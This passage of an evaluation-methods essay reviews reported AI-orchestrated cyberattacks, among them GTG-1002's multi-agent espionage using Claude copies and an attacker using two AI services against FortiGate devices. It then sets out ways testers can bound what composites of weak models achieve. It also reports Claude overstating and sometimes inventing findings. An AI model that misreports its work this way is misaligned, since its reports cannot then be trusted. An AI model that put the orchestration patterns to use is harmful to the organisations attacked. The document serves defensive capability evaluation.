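### An elaborate attack with one strong model

The argument that attackers may find a better orchestration depends on their looking for one. The best-documented case of this is a spying operation that Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful.

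GTG-1002 built software that divided each operation into tasks, gave the tasks to copies of Claude, kept track of progress over several days and combined the results. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from observation to a break-in. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

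The orchestration was elaborate, but its components were copies of one strong model. The attackers used mostly standard open-source tools and focused their own programming on connecting them. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check every claimed result. Better checking might have made the operation more effective, so even this well-funded group had probably not found the best arrangement.

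### Most attackers observed so far

A broader study by Anthropic staff suggests that GTG-1002 was unusual. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69 per cent had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malicious software, before an attack. Only 6.5 per cent had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. GTG-1002 used 30 of the attack techniques in a standard catalogue. The median account used 16, but some low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 differed from the other accounts in how it linked the techniques together.

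The study doesn't show how many of the 832 built an elaborate orchestration, because the catalogue has no entry for one. The sample is also not random, since Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify.

Later cases suggest that such methods are spreading. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that every class of attacker Anthropic investigated had adopted GTG-1002's way of working, and that publicly available software now provides much of the same scaffold. One group, GTG-10007, used a lead agent that divided work among many subagents and kept records between sessions. Two of its operators were undergraduates. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical of misuse.

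The same report shows that a search can be cheaper for criminals than for testers. Some attackers ran their models on access keys stolen from paying customers, and one political campaign did so for a month. For these attackers, the cost in the stopping rule is mostly their own time and the risk of being caught.

### Whether attackers have combined weak models

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the clearest published case of an attacker using different models together. In January and February 2026, a Russian-speaking person or small group gained access to more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. One wrote most of the tools and plans, and the other gave advice when the attacker got stuck inside a particular network.

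A human organised this composite, although AWS does not explain how work passed between the two services. According to AWS, the attacker had low to medium skill, could not adapt when conditions differed from the AI's plan, and abandoned well-defended targets for easier ones. The stopping rule explains the switch to easier targets well, because with so many of them available, another attempt on a hard one was not worth the effort. AWS does not name the models, so we can't tell whether either was weak.

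Another case, which Anthropic calls GTG-50029, involved one French-speaking activist who attacked political parties and media organisations. The activist's software managed several subagents, whose tasks included checking findings from different AI models. This is closer to a mixed group that checks its own work, but again nothing in the account of the software indicates that the models were weak.

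None of these attackers is known to have combined weak models to do something none of the models could do alone. Several clearly preferred stronger models to cleverer arrangements of weaker ones. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased version of Claude, and all of them failed. But the attackers in Anthropic's 2026 cyber cases caused harm using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, without its most capable ones, Fable and Mythos.

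The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has used such a composite, because the people who write these reports would probably not see it. Anthropic sees only what happens on its own service, and someone who runs open-weight models on a private computer leaves no record with any provider. AWS learned so much about its attacker only because that person had left plans and source code on a publicly accessible server. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that somebody has already used such a composite and, if so, a 0.1 chance that we would have heard about it. Hearing nothing would lower the 0.3 only to 0.28. Both figures are invented, but with any low chance of hearing, the estimate would fall only slightly.

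The observed cases count against the idea that a typical attacker will search harder than a competent team of testers. Most attackers in the reports used AI in fairly ordinary ways, and the one AWS studied gave up quickly. The concern is more justified for a small number of skilled and well-funded groups, and for what many people can find collectively. With the invented figures used earlier, 100 people who each try one new design would together have a detection rate of 0.87, although each would spend only $2,000. The rate would be much lower if they all started from the same idea.

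Only one of those people has to succeed and share the method. Researchers and companies also publish orchestrations for legitimate purposes. Land, for instance, released the full source code of the ARC-AGI-2 composite. An attacker who can adapt a published design has to do very little of the search that produced it.

Attackers' present behaviour is also a poor guide to what they would do if governments or developers restricted strong models more tightly. They now have little reason to combine weak models when they can rent a strong one or steal access to it. If that became much harder, a working combination of weak models would be worth more to them, and by the stopping rule they would search for longer. Anyone who uses a failed decomposition test to help justify such restrictions therefore needs to allow for more searching than has been observed so far.

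## Ways to bound what a combination of models could achieve

To bound what an attacker could do with a group of weak models, experimenters need an argument that also covers designs nobody has tried. Six such arguments are available, and each depends on an assumption that may be false. But most of them produce a number, which critics can dispute more easily than a general assurance.

### A stronger organiser than the attacker has

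In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer describes how testers can replace an unknown attacker with a "bounding adversary", a person, team or model at least as dangerous as the attacker. If the bounding adversary fails, the attacker should fail too. For a combination of weak models, the natural bounding adversary is a better organiser, with experts or a leading model planning the work and the weak models carrying it out.

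Testers need not limit the organiser's help, because each extra advantage makes a failure more convincing. But if a leading model gives instructions so detailed that it practically does the code audit itself, a success shows little about the weak models.

Clymer says that judging whether a stand-in is strong enough means comparing labour and skills. His example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which outnumbers the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably has more skill per person. For the code audit, three engineers working for a month put in about 60 working days. Twenty hobbyists who each work two weekends put in 80 days, with less skill. But a state agency with 50 specialists puts in 60 days of work in just over a day.

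Clymer thinks a developer probably can't find a bounding adversary for the entire machine-learning research community, whose new methods could make an open model much more dangerous over time. He suggests forecasting such improvements and repeating the test as methods advance. Each test then has to cover only current attackers, and the testers can read the same published research as they can. Retesting works only while the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can still withdraw it.

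Even skilled organisers may organise weak models badly. Clymer notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, check their score about eight times as often as human experts do. An engineer might plan one careful reading of each file when a small model would do better with fifty quick readings and a test of every report. A leading model isn't necessarily a better organiser, since Kim and colleagues found that groups with a strong organiser and weak workers did worse than groups with a weak organiser and strong workers. Testers can reduce this risk by having experts, a leading model and an automatic search each organise the weak models, then keeping the best result.

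### Replacing a part with a perfect one

An oracle component is a part of the composite that experimenters replace, for the test, with something that always answers correctly. In the code audit, they planted the defect themselves, so they can replace the checker with a program that correctly identifies which reports are true. If the composite still misses the defect, no improvement to the checker alone would have been enough, even one nobody has invented yet.

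AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, and then stalled. AISI cannot tell from the record whether such a stall means that a model lacks the security skill for a particular step or the ability to plan and act over a long task. Testers could find out by telling the model which step comes next and what it needs from the earlier steps. If the model then continued, planning would have been the obstacle.

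Replacing one part at a time can mislead. The table gives invented success rates for a composite with a planner, a checker and several readers.

| | Ordinary checker | Perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner | 0 | 0.01 |
| Perfect planner | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The composite fails because its planner and checker are both poor, although its readers are good enough. A team that replaced only one of those two parts would see it fail again and would probably blame the readers. Experimenters should therefore start by making everything perfect except the work they think the weak models can't do. If the composite still fails, they don't need to test the other combinations.

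Experimenters can supply a perfect checker because they know the answer, but they usually can't supply a perfect planner, because nobody knows the best plan for a particular group of weak models. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, describe a similar difficulty with training. A model might solve physics problems better by running simulations than by deriving exact solutions, so testers who train it only on derivations would underestimate it. An expert's plan could likewise suit experts better than it suits the models.

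The planner must also be free to divide the work differently, since the experimenters' own division may be what hides the defect.

### The least likely subtask

If a task requires several subtasks, it can't succeed more often than the least likely of them, because every success at the whole task includes a success at that subtask:

P(whole task) ≤ the smallest of P(subtask 1), P(subtask 2), and so on

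This limit holds whether or not the subtasks are independent. Testers should supply correct results from the earlier subtasks, so that an early mistake doesn't lower the measured success rate on a later subtask. The limit then applies even to a composite that does everything else perfectly.

Suppose the weak models fail the hardest subtask in all 150 trials. By the rule of three, their success rate is at most about 2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A combination that attempts the subtask once therefore completes the whole task at most about 2 per cent of the time, however good its other parts are.

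An attacker who can check whether the subtask worked can repeat it until it does. With 50 independent tries, the limit rises to 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. The table shows the limit for larger tests and more tries.

| Failures in the test, with no success | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 18% | 64% | nearly 100% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 2% | 9.5% | 63% |
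| 15,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% | 9.5% |

To keep the limit below 5 per cent for an attacker with 50 tries, testers need about 2,900 failures in a row.

Checking partial results helps an attacker even more when several subtasks are hard. Suppose a task has four independent subtasks, and the models succeed at each 2 per cent of the time. An attacker who can check only the final result will succeed about once in 6 million attempts. One who can check every subtask, and try each up to 50 times, will succeed 16 per cent of the time with no more than 200 tries in total.

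The 64 per cent figure assumes independent tries, so it is not a strict ceiling. The attacker's real chance is lower if the models always fail for the same reason, and it can be higher if each try builds on the last, as in the Princeton-led experiment where a model rewrote its prompt after every failure. Testers can allow for this by treating a whole sequence of 50 tries, with feedback, as one trial.

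Evaluators should also choose the subtask before they see the results, or retest it afterwards. If ten subtasks each have a success rate just above 2 per cent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will show no successes in 150 trials by luck.

The main weakness is that the limit applies only to the way the testers divided the task. Suppose the weak models can't tell from reading the code whether every caller checks the length of some data. An attacker could avoid that subtask by using ordinary software to list the callers, or by running the program to see whether it fails.

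To set a limit that covers every route to the goal, testers need to list all the routes and identify a hard subtask on each. If there are five routes and the chance of success on each is at most 2 per cent, an attacker who tries each route once succeeds at most 10 per cent of the time. Balesni and colleagues similarly recommend drawing a graph of all the capabilities that could lead to harm, but they say there is no agreed way to make sure nothing is missing.

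### Extending the curve and adding a margin

A result from a small budget can support a claim about a larger one if testers know how the score grows with the budget. Balesni and colleagues require an argument based on inability to use elicitation that comes close to the system's maximum performance, or a reliable way to extrapolate to it. Testers can plot the score against the budget, extend the line to what an attacker might spend, and add a safety margin.

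Suppose a combination of models completes 8 steps of The Last Ones with 25 million tokens, 10 with 50 million and 12 with 100 million, so that each doubling adds two steps. Reaching 1.6 billion tokens takes four more doublings, so an attacker who spends that many should reach about step 20. If serious harm begins at step 24, the margin is about four steps.

How far to extend the line depends on the price of tokens, which varies widely. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens on this range would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, at the developers' advertised prices. If both composites improved at the invented rate, an attacker with $1,000 could reach about step 21 at the first price, which would leave a safe margin, and about step 31 at the second, which would leave none.

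A better orchestration can raise the whole curve, so testers also need a margin for improvements in design. They could collect past redesigns of comparable systems and use the largest gain as the margin. If there were 19 past redesigns and the next one comes from the same population, its gain has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the margin. But if attackers make ten new redesigns, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 10 in 29, or about 34 per cent. The margin may also have to be very wide, since adapting the harness raised Gemma's average success rate by 49 percentage points in the business tasks described earlier.

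Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the capability threshold conservatively, so that some improvement after the test doesn't immediately make the system dangerous. They also suggest watching public leaderboards for new methods, but acknowledge that some people have reasons to keep their improvements secret.

Extrapolation doesn't work when the score is zero at every budget tested, because a line through zeros predicts zero at any larger budget. A combination with one missing part could score zero throughout and then succeed as soon as somebody added the part. Testers can instead give credit for completed steps, as AISI does. Balesni and colleagues also mention splitting the task into smaller steps and estimating the overall chance of success from those. For example, ten independent steps that each succeed half the time give a chance of about 1 in 1,000. Unlike the limit set by the hardest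 subtask, this estimate can be too low, for instance if success at one step makes success at the next more likely.

### Treating a composite as a later, stronger model

Testers can test a stronger single model instead of searching for ways to combine weak ones. This assumes that combining weak models adds no more capability than a certain number of months of progress would. Suppose open-weight models trail the best closed models by six months, and combining them makes up only three of those months. A combination of open models is then weaker than a closed model that testers can examine today. If that closed model fails the task after thorough elicitation, the combination should fail too.

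The margin depends on how far open models trail. According to Epoch AI, the lag on its general capabilities index has averaged four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Those 8 points are similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A composite that gained 8 points over its best open model would therefore have no margin left. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag for cyber capabilities, based on GLM-5.3. The table compares these figures with AISI's.

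| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability index | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability index | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short security tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI, July 2026 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| AISI, earlier internal tests | Open models released from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |

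The shorter figures are more cautious because they put the composite closer to the closed model. AISI also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to elicit their abilities. By contrast, *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies whose service can reduce the models' performance.

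An average lag can also be much smaller than the lag on a crucial step. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint test by the British and American AI institutes. Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model on offensive cyber tasks, but it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and could not complete the hardest levels of exploit development.

A composite may not resemble any later model, though. The composite that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks was far more reliable than its component over a million moves, but no better at inventing a strategy. On a long task that divides easily, such a composite might succeed where a stronger single model fails. A closed model is a much safer stand-in for the composite on a task with one very hard step. Researchers could measure how much combining models helps by recording how long it takes a single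 model to match an earlier composite on the same test. They would need to do this for several kinds of task.

### What a theorem can rule out

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many designs, provided they all satisfy its assumptions. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) studies agents arranged in a tree, all answering the same yes-or-no question. Each small group at the bottom passes its answers to an agent above, which passes on the majority answer, and this repeats up to the top.

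Liu and colleagues measure an agent's advantage over guessing by its bias, the probability of a correct answer minus the probability of a wrong one. An agent that is right 52.5 per cent of the time has a bias of 0.05. When the bias is small, each layer multiplies it by approximately

α = γ(ρ + (1 − ρ)g)

Here γ measures how reliably messages get through. If the recipient misreads 5 per cent of them, γ is 1 − 2 × 0.05, or 0.9. The term ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors, which is 0 when they err independently and close to 1 when they nearly always err together. The last term, g, is the gain from a majority vote among independent agents, which is 1.5 for groups of three, 1.875 for groups of five and 2.71 for groups of eleven.

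If α is 1 or less, adding layers moves the accuracy of the final answer towards that of a coin toss. If α is above 1, accuracy rises with each layer until it levels off, below 100 per cent unless every message gets through correctly. Liu and colleagues call the sharp change at α = 1 a phase transition. The table applies their formula to four designs.

| Group size | Message reliability (γ) | Shared errors (ρ) | α | Effect of more layers |
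|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.53 | A weak advantage grows |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.92 | It disappears |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.07 | It grows slowly |
| 11 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.21 | It grows |

Experimenters who tried only the second design would correctly report that larger groups did worse. An attacker could reverse that result by mixing models that make different mistakes, as in the third design, or by using larger groups, as in the fourth.

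The theory also limits how fast accuracy can grow with the number of agents. N agents can increase the bias by at most a factor of √N, so a tenfold increase takes at least 100 agents. The first design falls well short of that maximum, since 625 agents in four layers could raise an accuracy of 52.5 per cent to at most about 64 per cent.

Liu and colleagues compare this growth with what a single agent gains from the same computation. If a single agent's bias grows in proportion to its computation raised to the power β, a tree can grow faster only when its own exponent, log α / log b, is greater than β, where b is the group size. The tree's exponent is never more than 0.5, so if β is 0.5 or higher, giving the computation to one agent is at least as good while both are still improving. This matters to someone who wants the most from a given amount of computation, but an attacker may accept an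 inefficient tree if its components are the only models available.

The proof does not cover combinations that can check an answer. If 625 agents each have an independent 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, and a program can recognise a correct solution, the group will solve it 99.8 per cent of the time. A majority vote would not help, because nearly all the answers would be wrong. The main theorem also leaves out agents that work on different parts of a task or send more than a yes or no.

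Liu and colleagues tested the threshold only in simulations built on the same assumptions. They describe their model as a way to diagnose which constraint limits a group, not as a source of precise predictions. In a decomposition experiment, the model is most useful for choosing what to try next. If measurements show that messages often go wrong, longer messages may help. If the agents share most of their errors, experimenters should try a more varied set of models.

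### Where a bound fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The template by Goemans and colleagues starts with the claim that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides it into claims about particular attackers and targets. One such claim is that the system can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. Testers check this with sets of security puzzles and compare the scores with what people at each level can do.

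The template includes a separate claim that testers did not under-elicit the system. How much elicitation is needed depends on the attacker. For the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving prompts, training and scaffolds until they see diminishing returns and no longer find failures with trivial causes.

To cover composites, a developer would have to add them to the set-ups it tests and extend this claim to their orchestration. Testing with a stronger organiser and running oracle tests can support the extended claim. The hardest-subtask limit and the extrapolated curve can show how far the composite is from the threshold.

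The template covers one system, so extending it to combinations is difficult for open-weight models. A developer who publishes a model would need to consider combinations with other companies' models, including ones released later. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case for an open model may need more foresight. They also ask developers to list "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. One defeater for a combination of models is that the task could be divided among them in a way that wasn't tested.

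They treat each claim as either true or false, but suggest that later versions could attach probabilities. Suppose a safety case needs five claims, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 59 per cent. It could be as low as 50 per cent if no two claims ever fail together, or as high as 90 per cent if they always fail together. A safety case can therefore be much less likely to hold than any single claim in it, and adding a claim about composites lowers the probability further unless the evidence for that claim is very good.

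### What a negative result should report

Readers can apply these arguments only if the experimenters publish enough detail. A report of a failed decomposition experiment should cover at least the seven things in the table, which uses an invented code audit in October 2026 as an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Components | Three named open-weight models with their versions and settings, organised by software |
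| Designs tried | 12 designs by one team, using two ways of dividing the work; five abandoned early |
| Budget | 40 attempts per completed design, 100 million tokens per attempt, 500 hours of engineering |
| Curve | Best score still rising at 100 million tokens; no gain from the last four designs |
| Hints given | The type of defect, but not its location |
| Oracle tests | Perfect checker: 0 of 40 attempts succeeded. Perfect checker and expert plan: 6 of 40 |
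| Expiry date | November 2026, or earlier if a better open model or a relevant new orchestration appears |

The composite's failure in this experiment is only weak evidence that no combination of these models could succeed. The 12 designs covered only two ways of dividing the work, and the curve had not levelled off. Most importantly, the models sometimes found the defect when they had an expert's plan and a perfect checker, and an attacker with security expertise might be able to supply something close to both.

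The expiry date depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Suppose a closed model could already pass the audit alone in October 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, a single open model should be able to pass between February and May 2027. If combining open models brings this forward by three months, a composite could pass between November 2026 and February 2027, and the report should use the earliest date, November 2026. If no closed model can pass yet, the result may stay valid for longer, but the experimenters must then predict when one will pass. AISI warns that its measured lag does not show whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

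If the task is hazardous, publishing the designs in full could help attackers continue the search. Goemans and colleagues recommend giving the elicitation report and the transcripts of individual runs to independent reviewers. The experimenters could publish the number of designs, the budgets, the curves and the expiry date, but explain how each design worked only to the reviewers.
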